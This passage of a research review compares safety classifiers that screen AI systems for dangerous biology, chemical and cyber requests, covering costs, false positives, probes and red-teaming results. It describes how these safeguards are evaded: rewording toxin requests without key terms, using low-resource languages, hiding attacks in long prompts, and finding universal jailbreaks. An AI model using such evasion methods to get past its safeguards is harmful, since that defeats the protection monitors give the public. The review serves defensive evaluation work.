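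They also built a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases, harmless or harmful, and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were too wide to be sure of the exact ranking.

These savings don't come from narrowing either, because the probes and the language models were all used to detect cyber misuse. Narrowing the question in a prompted judge's instructions probably saves very little compute, since the judge still has to process the whole conversation. Narrowing saves much more when it allows a first stage that uses little compute to filter out most conversations before they reach the judge.

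The more closely ordinary traffic resembles the domain, the less of it a first stage can keep from later stages. Harmful cyber requests look a lot like defensive security work and somewhat like everyday programming. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The 0.7% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the Google test used only coding prompts and a single probe. Still, the higher rate suggests that keeping refusals low may be harder for a cyber classifier than for a chemical weapons classifier, even if both domains look equally narrow in a policy document.

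When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks.

### Ten attacks in ten million exchanges

Suppose a developer handles 10 million exchanges a day and uses a classifier with the rates of Anthropic's production system. The probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges, and the system blocks 0.05%. Suppose also that ten of these exchanges are real attacks and the system catches nine, though both of those numbers are invented.

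| | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000,000 |
| Escalated by the probe | 550,000 |
| Blocked | 5,000 |
| Real attacks blocked | 9 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 4,991 |
| Real attacks missed | 1 |

Only 9 of the 5,000 blocks (0.18%) are real attacks, even though the classifier catches 90% of attacks and correctly allows more than 99.9% of harmless exchanges. Catching the tenth attack would raise the share of blocks that are real attacks only to 0.2%. If attacks were a hundred times as common and the system still made 5,000 blocks, 900 of them (18%) would be real attacks.

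For half of the blocked exchanges to be real attacks, the system could wrongly block only nine exchanges a day, or fewer than one in a million. No published classifier has a false-positive rate close to that on real traffic. A single block is therefore very weak evidence against a user, and a developer who closed accounts after one block would mostly punish innocent people. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, but they still need careful interpretation because biologists ask borderline questions more often than most users.

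Human review has the same problem. At two minutes per block, reviewing 5,000 blocks a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, to find nine attacks. At the 0.38% rate from 2025, the same traffic would produce 38,000 blocks a day, assuming for simplicity that the rate applied to each exchange.

### How the costs add up across domains

A developer that worries about ten domains could run ten classifiers like this one. If each blocks 0.05% of traffic and they never block the same exchange, together they block 0.5%, or 50,000 exchanges a day. If their errors are independent, a few exchanges trigger two classifiers, and the total falls only to 0.499%. It would be much lower only if the classifiers often wrongly blocked the same exchanges, which is more likely for neighbouring subjects such as chemistry and biology than for biology and fraud.

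| Domain classifiers | Most exchanges blocked per day | Most exchanges escalated per day | Rough compute overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 550,000 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 1,650,000 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 5,500,000 | 8.3% |

Even ten classifiers would use less compute than the single 2025 system did. Refusals are the more serious limit, because users experience the combined rate from all the classifiers. A developer could hold that rate at 0.05% by allowing each classifier only 0.005%, but would have to raise every threshold and would miss more attacks in every domain.

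A developer could also combine several domains in one classifier. Anthropic already does this to some extent, since its CBRN constitution covers four kinds of weapon. A combined classifier needs only one allowance for false positives and processes each escalated exchange once. But with enough domains added, it becomes a general-purpose safeguard, and the developer loses whatever accuracy the narrow focus provided.

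### The costs that compute figures leave out

Classifiers also need expert labour. Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues used, and the harmless questions that resembled attacks. The number of examples was modest, with 1,928 short attacks in a training set of 3,175 prompts.

Training can also be more expensive than you would expect from the finished probe. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and some probes trained on short prompts missed nearly all attacks hidden in long ones. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. The team eventually found probe designs that did almost as well after training only on short prompts. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

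Some of this work carries over to other domains. Kramár and colleagues tested the same probe designs on a small open model and found that they performed well on unrelated tasks, such as sorting news by topic. A developer adding a domain could probably reuse the probe design, the training software and the collection of ordinary traffic, but would need new expert labels, a new constitution and new attack questions.

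Red-teaming is harder to reuse. In tests of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break it. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000, or only about $20 an hour, not counting the cost of staff who ran the programme and checked the results. A week-long public demonstration of the chemical weapons system took roughly another 3,700 hours and led to $55,000 in prizes.

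Cunningham and colleagues then had attackers test all four systems in their comparison, with nearly 1.7 million queries in total and maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The testing covered only CBRN, so it provides little information about whether a similar classifier would work against cyberattacks.

Testing also has to continue after launch. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming because a developer that relies on synthetic tests can end up with a classifier that does well only on those tests. Testers also need access to the whole system, since ordinary software bugs can defeat a good classifier. In the 2025 prototype, one bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

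A developer with ten domain classifiers has to maintain ten sets of rules and expert labels, and retrain and test all ten classifiers as attacks and models change. A general-purpose safeguard needs only one training cycle, but it still needs most of the testing. To find out whether it stops requests about biological weapons, the developer has to hire people who know enough biology to attack it, and do the same for every other dangerous subject.

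## Which detects dangerous requests better, a specialised or a general classifier?

The simplest way to compare classifiers is to give them the same labelled requests and count what each one flags. Researchers ran several of these tests in 2025 and 2026, and the results seem to conflict. Classifiers trained on a subject did better on that subject than general guard models, but ordinary language models given a short instruction did better than products built for moderation. The tests didn't include the main model's refusal training or the checks on its answers, so a complete system might still block requests that a classifier missed.

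### Concealed threats in biology

In August 2026, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, published *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, which tested six open guard models on biology problems. One was Shieldstral, which the French developer Mistral had released a few days earlier. LatchBio took 73 problems from its own benchmark. In 33, the request hid something dangerous, such as a disguised pathogen genome or an attempt to evade DNA suppliers' screening. The other 40 were routine research tasks. LatchBio pasted each problem's data files into the prompt, ran every guard three times on each problem and took the majority verdict.

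| Guard model | Threats flagged (of 33) | Routine tasks flagged (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 8 (24%) | More than half |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12%) |

Llama Guard 4, the most accurate of the six guards, judged 43 of the 73 problems correctly, while a guard that flagged nothing would have judged 40 correctly. It is also uncertain whether Llama Guard 4 can tell the two groups apart, because with samples this small, a guard that flagged problems at random would produce a gap as wide as 76% versus 55% about one time in fifteen.

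Llama Guard 4's labels are another reason for doubt. Over the repeated runs, it applied the category that includes biological weapons to legitimate research 34 times and to threats only 3 times. It labelled most of the threats it caught "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the prompts contained scripts and sequence files. Among routine tasks, the guards most often refused those that named a familiar disease or hazard. Five of the six refused a malaria project based on a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. Qwen3Guard labelled that project sexual content.

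Shieldstral returns a score instead of a verdict, so LatchBio could check whether a different threshold would have helped. LatchBio used AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen threat a higher score than a randomly chosen routine task. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Shieldstral's AUC was 0.41, so it tended to rate the threats as safer than the routine work, and changing the threshold would not have fixed that. However, with 33 threats and 40 routine tasks, the uncertainty range is about 0.28 to 0.54. The result is good evidence that Shieldstral couldn't separate these two groups, but weak evidence that it rates threats as safer than routine work in general.

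OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, so LatchBio could also examine why it failed. The model cited the policy in roughly three-quarters of its runs and often discussed dual-use research, yet it classified the request as harmless in 84% of the runs on threats. In one problem, a malicious piece of DNA was presented as a tool for improving crops. The model described this as normal gene editing and never analysed the DNA. It made the opposite mistake with the malaria project, where it described the work as defensive but still counted a specific engineering design as uplift.

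Longer reasoning didn't consistently help. On threats, runs that reached the right verdict had a median of 343 words of reasoning, compared with 141 for runs that got it wrong. On routine tasks the pattern reversed, with 202 words for right verdicts and 321 for wrong ones.

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard both classify text according to a written policy. LatchBio gave them a policy that covered only biological threats, so they were acting as domain classifiers, but they still missed most of the threats. A policy can include an instruction to look for concealed pathogens, but it doesn't give the model the knowledge to recognise them. LatchBio didn't run the two models with a broad policy, so we can't tell from its test whether the narrow policy helped or hurt.

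There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. LatchBio wrote both the problems and the report, and over-cautious safeguards inconvenience its customers. The prompts also contained hundreds of letters of raw DNA, whereas developers train guard models mainly on conversations. WildGuard sometimes repeated a phrase or made up DNA sequences instead of classifying. LatchBio accepts that the tasks differ from what some of the guards were trained on, but argues that a guard meant to stop weapons should handle biology. That is a fair standard for a product, but the mismatch makes the test harder to use for comparing narrow and general classifiers. None of the six guards was trained on examples written specifically about biology.

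### A classifier trained on toxin requests

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a specialised classifier called BioSafe-Guard. They started with a small language model already trained on biomedical papers and fine-tuned it on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 requests to design harmless proteins. They then tested it on 631 new toxin requests and 300 new harmless ones.

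| Classifier | Toxin requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.5% | 11.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.9% | 9.3% |

BioSafe-Guard caught more dangerous requests and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones than Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, even though it is much smaller. It has 340 million parameters, while Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion and ShieldGemma has 9 billion.

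The researchers also sent the toxin requests to 32 language models and used prediction software to check whether the returned protein sequences looked both plausible and toxic. Without a guard, Gemini 3 Flash produced such a sequence for 50.7% of the requests. With BioSafe-Guard in front of them, no model exceeded 0.5%. These results are computer predictions, and nobody made the proteins to test them.

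This near-zero failure rate depends heavily on how closely the test data resembled the training data. No protein appears in both sets, but all the proteins come from UniProt, a public protein database. The toxin requests in both sets describe proteins by source organism, family and biological effect. The researchers checked that the harmless test requests didn't mention toxins or pathogens. A classifier could therefore score very well by detecting words such as "toxin" and "venom", even if it had learned no biology.

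Some evidence suggests that BioSafe-Guard relied heavily on vocabulary. BERT-base, a general language model a third of its size with no biomedical pre-training, flagged 97.8% of the toxin requests after fine-tuning on the same 600 examples. The seven requests that BioSafe-Guard missed contained no explicit threat words, and it gave five of them a score below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of these asked for an insulin-like peptide, which sounds like diabetes research.

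Quan and colleagues tested the problem directly by rewording 50 of the toxin requests in four ways: as a student's question, as medical research, with near-synonyms in place of technical terms, and without any word that named a toxin, an organism or its target in the body.

| Classifier | Original wording | Student's question | Synonyms | Medical research | Key words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
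| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 96% | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| BERT-base, same training | 97.8% | 98% | 96% | 82% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.5% | 12% | 52% | 0% | 8% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 80% is a more realistic estimate of BioSafe-Guard's performance against someone trying to avoid detection, though with only 50 requests the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The general guards did far worse, flagging almost nothing once the obvious words were removed. The comparison with BERT-base suggests that training on toxin requests accounts for most of BioSafe-Guard's advantage over the general guards, and that biomedical pre-training accounts for the rest, which is the difference between 54% and 80%.

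Biomedical pre-training also reduced false positives on ordinary biology. When the researchers put BERT-large, a larger general model, in front of Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini's score on a set of biology exam questions fell from 94% to 55.5% because the classifier blocked questions. With BioSafe-Guard, which was pre-trained on biomedical text, the score fell by less than one percentage point. Both classifiers were trained on the same protein requests, and neither was trained on exam questions.

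The most important missing test is how often BioSafe-Guard flags legitimate requests from scientists who work on toxins. The reworded set contained only dangerous requests, so it can't measure how often the classifier would flag, for example, a real medical research proposal about venom. The three harmless requests that BioSafe-Guard flagged suggest it may flag such proposals too. One concerned a protein from tick saliva that researchers study as an anticoagulant, and the other two concerned bacterial proteins with medical or scientific uses. A developer can't tell from these results whether BioSafe-Guard distinguishes dangerous toxin work from legitimate toxin work or only distinguishes toxins from other topics.

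The same experiments are another hint that narrow instructions are a poor substitute for narrow training. ShieldGemma flagged 51% of the toxin requests under a general policy about dangerous content, but only about 25% under a policy written for the domain. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 84% under either policy.

Large general models did badly at a related task. Quan and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whether each of 631 answers from Gemini 3 Flash was a genuine biosecurity threat. Prediction software had classed 320 of the answers as plausible toxins. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified none of these, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, identified 56 (17.5%). The researchers conclude that judging a protein sequence needs specialised tools because reading it as text isn't enough.

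The software and the language models had somewhat different tasks, though. A short protein can resemble a spider toxin without being a serious threat to public health, so a model could reasonably leave it unflagged. GPT-5.2 did much better when asked only whether a sequence was toxic, identifying 76.6% of those the software had flagged. However, the researchers warn that most of the models tended to answer yes to nearly all of these narrower questions, which inflates such figures.

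### Technical language in finance, medicine and law

Specialist vocabulary can also hide less catastrophic harms. In finance, a "haircut" is the amount a lender subtracts from an asset's value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to obscure high haircuts in asset valuations may be planning to mislead investors, but a guard that recognises only the everyday meaning of the word will not detect the problem.

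In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model for requests of this kind. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them, and kept the examples where at least two of three other language models agreed on the type of harm. This process produced about 20,000 of the 57,000 training examples. The rest were general safety data on subjects such as violence, harassment and fraud.

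They report results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 falls when either precision or recall is low, so a guard with perfect precision that catches only half of the harmful prompts has an F1 of 67%. The researchers also retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, which shows what those examples contributed.

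| Guard model | F1 on specialist prompts | F1 on specialist answers | Average F1 on public prompt benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% | 85.7% |
| ExpGuard without specialist examples | 85.3% | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% | 84.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 82.9% | 87.2% | 75.5% |

ExpGuard beats WildGuard by 8.9 points on prompts, and the specialist examples account for 8.0 of those points. On answers it leads by 15.3 points, but the specialist examples account for only 0.7, so most of that lead must come from the general data or the training method. One likely reason the specialist examples help less on answers is that an answer spells out what the jargon in the question meant, which makes harm easier to recognise.

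ExpGuard is a general-purpose safeguard trained on additional specialist examples from three subjects. Its results support adding such examples, but they don't support narrowing a classifier's scope. At least in these subjects, the added examples didn't reduce its performance on general benchmarks and may have improved it slightly.

As with BioSafe-Guard, the training and test prompts came from the same process, so some of the 8 points may come from learning GPT-4o's writing style. The labels are open to question too. People with relevant professional experience checked only the finance part of the test, and they had co-written the paper. One prompt labelled harmful is about how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, a practice the researchers themselves say isn't always illegal. Reasonable developers could disagree about such a prompt, and a guard that classified it as harmless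 would lose points.

ExpGuard's advantage over WildGuard also became marginal when the researchers disguised specialist prompts with known jailbreak methods. ExpGuard was clearly ahead after they retrained it with 270 specialist jailbreak prompts, which they had generated with one of the attack methods used in the test.

### The "bitter lesson" argument

The best-known case against specialised safeguards is *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025). The title refers to an old observation in AI research that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built for a particular task. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that this also holds for detecting misuse, because recognising a harmful request in an unfamiliar form depends on general understanding.

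They built a benchmark called BELLS with 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 openly harmful prompts, and used jailbreak techniques to produce over 5,000 disguised versions. They tested five products on it that companies could use to monitor language models. They also turned six ordinary models into prompted judges, with an instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The BELLS score gives half its weight to avoiding false positives:

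score = ¼ × (share of disguised harmful prompts caught) + ¼ × (share of direct harmful prompts caught) + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

| System | Type | BELLS score | False positive rate | Direct CBRN requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompted judge | 0.926 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 0.890 | 6.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | Prompted judge | 0.825 | 10.6% | 100% |
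| NeMo | Product | 0.820 | 18.9% | 100% |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 0.810 | 10.1% | 63% |
| LLM Guard | Product | 0.700 | 0.0% | 0% |
| LangKit | Product | 0.665 | 6.3% | 20% |
| Prompt Guard | Product | 0.646 | 0.6% | 0% |

All six prompted judges scored higher than all five products, although the lowest-scoring judge, Mistral Large, led NeMo by much less than the margin of error. The scoring is lenient because a system that flags nothing starts with 0.5. LLM Guard scored 0.700 despite catching less than 1% of the openly harmful prompts.

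Most of these products were designed for a different task from the one BELLS tested. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard look for signs of a jailbreak, such as an elaborate role-playing scenario. LLM Guard caught about 80% of the disguised prompts, but a plain question about making a weapon contains no jailbreak for it to detect. Mariaccia and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a real filter must deal with every kind of misuse. That is a good reason not to rely on a jailbreak detector alone, but it doesn't show that knowledge of one subject makes a classifier worse at that subject.

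NeMo, the best of the products, weakens the contrast further because it is also a prompted judge. It works by giving a detailed prompt to GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. It caught nearly as many harmful prompts as GPT-4, and over 80% of the difference between their scores comes from its higher false positive rate. The comparison is mainly evidence that GPT-4 is a better judge than GPT-3.5. This supports the claim that general ability matters, but provides very little evidence about specialisation.

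BELLS and the biology tests don't contradict each other, because the products in BELLS specialise by function, in moderation or in detecting jailbreaks, while BioSafe-Guard specialises by subject. A classifier can also combine a capable general model with a narrow subject, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't test that system because it wasn't publicly available, but they describe it as part of the generalist approach, since it relies on general language models throughout, and they recommend that developers invest in it. Their argument against weak models that match patterns doesn't rule out a domain classifier built on a strong model.

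The general models failed on one kind of prompt, harmful requests for expert advice. The six judges caught between 3% and 30% of these, while Llama Guard 4, tested separately on the direct prompts, caught 47%. A judge instructed only to flag harm depends on what the model already classes as harmful. It will flag a request to build a bomb, but its instruction doesn't specify that a particular developer also wants to block certain kinds of professional advice. Llama Guard 4's list of categories probably helped it here, even though it did worse than the judges on most other subjects.

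Some models answered requests even though they classified the same requests as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. Having a model judge each request before answering it could therefore prevent some harm, even if the same model does both.

BELLS is now mainly of historical interest, because Mariaccia and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2025 on models that have since been replaced. They tested single prompts without the model's answers, and did not include any classifier that a frontier developer uses on its own products. GPT-4 also helped to label the prompts, which may have raised its score slightly. The perfect CBRN scores come from 30 openly harmful prompts, so they do not measure detection of concealed requests like those in LatchBio's test.

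*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is a partial follow-up that compares only guard models. It tested 14 of them on 79,331 texts, after removing material on weapons and cybercrime, and found no significant relationship between a model's size and the share of harmful text it caught. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, caught 84%, while gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, caught 25%. This result may not count against the bitter lesson, because the models also differed in how readily they flag anything. Qwen Guard has a middle label for controversial content, which the researchers counted as unsafe. Scored this way, it also flagged about 46% of the safe texts. If they had counted the label as safe, Qwen Guard would have caught only 47% of the harmful ones.

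Harsh and colleagues also conclude that general guards beat specialised ones, but they base this on a single small model for detecting hate speech, which caught 16% of the harmful text. The model caught only 20% of the hate speech, so its results don't show how a competent specialised model would perform outside its own subject.

Llama Guard 4 shows that a guard can rank high on one test and low on another. It flagged more threats than any other guard for which LatchBio gives a figure, but it came twelfth of 14 on this test, catching 33% of the harmful text. A developer who wants to stop biological weapons therefore needs results from a test about biological weapons.

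### Sending each conversation to a specialist

If different guards are good at different subjects, as *Poly-Guard* also found, a developer could use several and send each conversation to the right one. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such a system, RouteGuard, in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. A router model identifies the subjects in which a conversation may be dangerous. The system then passes the conversation to small expert guards for those subjects and combines their results. If the router identifies no subject, the system treats the conversation as safe.

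RouteGuard has five experts, which cover cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, social risks and the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software). Each expert is a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. Mo and colleagues trained the experts on parts of a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. For comparison, they also trained single guards on the whole range of harms.

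The best version of RouteGuard distinguished safe from unsafe conversations about as well as the best single guard, with F1 scores of 91.48% and 91.38%. On conversations from two datasets not used in training, the scores were 66.33% and 66.11%. RouteGuard was better at identifying the type of harm in these unfamiliar conversations, with an F1 of 53% against 46%. That would help a developer who responds differently to different harms, but it matters less to one who only wants to block them.

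The router probably explains why the overall gain was so small. It has to detect every kind of danger before an expert can assess it, so it works as a general-purpose safeguard, and an expert can't catch a threat that the router has classed as safe. With a router of only 0.6 billion parameters, RouteGuard's F1 for unsafe conversations was 88.7%, lower than the 89.8% of a single guard of that size. OpenAI's topic filter has an easier task because it only has to recognise biology.

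Comparing the experts with the single guards on each subject is a better test of specialisation itself. The scores below are F1 for naming the types of harm within each subject.

| Subject | Expert, 0.6 billion parameters | Single guard, 0.6 billion | Single guard, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions of AI agents | 94.4% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Physical harm | 78.6% | 73.1% | 78.3% |
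| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Social risks | 70.7% | 68.9% | 74.2% |

The study by Mo and colleagues comes closest of those here to isolating the effect of a narrow scope, because its experts and single guards start from the same family of models and draw on the same collection of conversations. The small expert beat a single guard 13 times its size by 11 points on agents and 2 points on cybersecurity, was about level on physical harm, and did worse on the other two subjects. Mo and colleagues also tested five guards that each covered every subject. With a router of 4 billion parameters, the five specialists did better than these five generalists, so the benefit doesn't come just from using more models.

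The pattern makes sense if specialisation helps most where a subject has its own rules. An agent that deletes emails without permission has done something wrong, but nothing in the text looks like hate speech, violence or fraud, and a guard trained on all of these harms at once may distinguish them less clearly. Social risks such as hate speech are closer to what any guard model can already detect. If so, biological weapons should resemble the subjects where the specialised guards did well, since the danger often depends on technical details. But Mo and colleagues had no separate biology guard, and they measured how accurately the guards named each harm, not how many attacks each guard stopped at a fixed refusal rate, which a developer would need to know before choosing one.

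## Can a narrow classifier match the model inside its domain?

A classifier can catch 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests and still be easy to defeat, because an attacker can look for the other 1%. To match the model within a domain, a classifier therefore has to match its worst-case performance as well as its average performance.

Let X be the set of exchanges that the model can understand and act on, and let D be the part of X where its help would give dangerous uplift. A classifier f returns 1 when it flags an exchange and 0 when it doesn't. It has parity within the domain if it meets these two conditions:

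for every x in D: P(f(x) = 1) ≥ 1 − ε

for ordinary traffic outside D: P(f(x) = 1) ≤ α

Here ε is the largest acceptable chance of missing a dangerous exchange, and α is the highest tolerable false-positive rate. A classifier that flagged everything would meet the first condition, but the second rules it out. Neither condition requires the classifier to recognise other kinds of harm, such as fraud. Full parity would replace D with every part of X where the model's help could do harm.

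Developers can estimate α from real traffic. Anthropic's production system for CBRN weapons blocks 0.05% of queries, so its α is at most about 0.0005. Measuring ε is much harder because ε depends on the worst exchange in D, which a test may not include.

### A narrow subject in any form

D covers a narrow subject but a wide range of forms. A dangerous question about a pathogen can come in any language, file type or notation that the model reads, and D contains nearly all of these versions.

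Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100,000 harmful questions, 1,000 of them about biological weapons, and that the model can understand each question in 500 forms. A general-purpose safeguard has to handle 50 million combinations of question and form, while a biology classifier has to handle only 500,000. The biology classifier's task is a hundred times smaller, but it still has to handle all 500 forms.

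Now suppose the classifier catches everything in 495 of the forms and nothing in the other five. Its average detection rate is 99%, but it fails the first condition for any useful value of ε. Someone who tried the forms in random order would find a gap after about 84 attempts on average, and that gap would be a universal jailbreak because it would work for every question in the domain. Wei and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in refusal training.

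Some forms matter less because the model works badly in them. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks of kinds that had got past Anthropic's 2025 design. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. If a form damages the model's reasoning badly enough, its answers may give no uplift, and the exchange then falls outside D. Developers can't count on this, because the damage varied a lot between the two attacks, and later research cited by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, suggests that it disappears as models become more capable.

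There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a small filter can match the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some models have no reliable prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. Any filter that fast would fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Restricting the filter to one subject would not obviously help, because the difficulty comes from the difference in computing power.

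Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't show that filters must fail on real chatbots. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, whereas linear probes use them.

### Does a probe inherit the model's reading ability?

A probe uses the main model's internal representation of the text, so it may detect danger in a language that a small external classifier handles poorly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small guard model for Russian, notes that developers train and evaluate published guards mainly in English.

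Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for signs of harm in the activations of three small open models, using prompts in 23 languages. They averaged each model's activations over harmful prompts (μ_H) and harmless prompts (μ_N), and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

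Here h(x) is the model's activation at the end of prompt x, and s(x) is the harmfulness score. The researchers calculated v from ten widely used languages and applied it to languages with less training data, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the widely used languages but only 43.9% in the six languages with the least data. The score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. The models often represented the harm internally and answered anyway, and a probe should be most useful in such cases.

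However, harmful prompts in the less common languages tended to have lower scores, so a threshold suited to English could miss them. Resetting the threshold with one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved detection, but an attacker may use a language that the developer didn't anticipate and so didn't reset the threshold for.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such results depend on easy comparisons. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. In one test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. In the other, the two groups had similar wording. These are some of their AUC figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

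| Language | Harmless prompts look different | Harmless prompts look similar |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

When the wording was similar, the Amharic probe did barely better than guessing. A second model showed the same pattern. The researchers used machine translation, but bad translations probably don't explain the whole drop. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by the researchers' measure, yet AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese.

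The harder test is closer to a biology classifier's real task, since legitimate virology looks a lot like dangerous virology. A probe this weak would have to block most legitimate biology requests in Amharic to catch most of the dangerous ones. The result may not carry over to frontier models, which probably read Amharic much better than a 7-billion-parameter model. A model that reads a language badly is also less able to give dangerous help in it.

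Probes can respond to superficial features in English too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes on four models with simple classifiers that use only the text. On prompts where alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless requests, the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text classifier. On a second set, written by other people, the probes' AUCs fell to 0.669–0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in that set that sounded harmful.

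Google's cyber experiments allow a more direct comparison, because Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash alongside two judges, Flash and the smaller Flash Lite, prompted with the same instructions.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
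| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| Probe that averages over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Probe chosen by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% |

Flash Lite did almost as well as Flash on short attacks but missed nine times as many as Flash did in long prompts. The subject was the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from the form of the prompts. This is good evidence that a small judge can have enough knowledge of a domain and still fail to match the larger model within it. But larger models aren't always better at detection, since Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than Flash in both short and long prompts.

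The averaging probe's failure on long prompts shows that access to the model's activations isn't enough either. Even the probe the researchers chose missed about twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash did when Flash was asked to judge them. Some of that gap may be because Flash was stricter, since it also flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the probe did. A probe seems to gain part of the model's ability to understand text, and how much depends on the probe's design and training data.

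### The red-teaming record

Published tests can't measure ε directly, but red-teaming gives some idea of how hard it is to find a gap. Cunningham and colleagues gave paid attackers eight questions about CBRN weapons and asked them to find a single method that worked on all eight. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five questions, it produced answers detailed enough to score at least half of what an unguarded model scored on a checklist for that question.

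| System | Hours of testing | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Universal jailbreaks (all eight questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | Not reported | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Not reported | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | Not reported | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the paid programme |
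| Production system | 1,736 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

The four universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' estimates. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the production system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30.

The production system has the best record, but the counts of high-risk vulnerabilities are small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, the chance of one or none would be nearly 50%, so the comparison with that system is even weaker.

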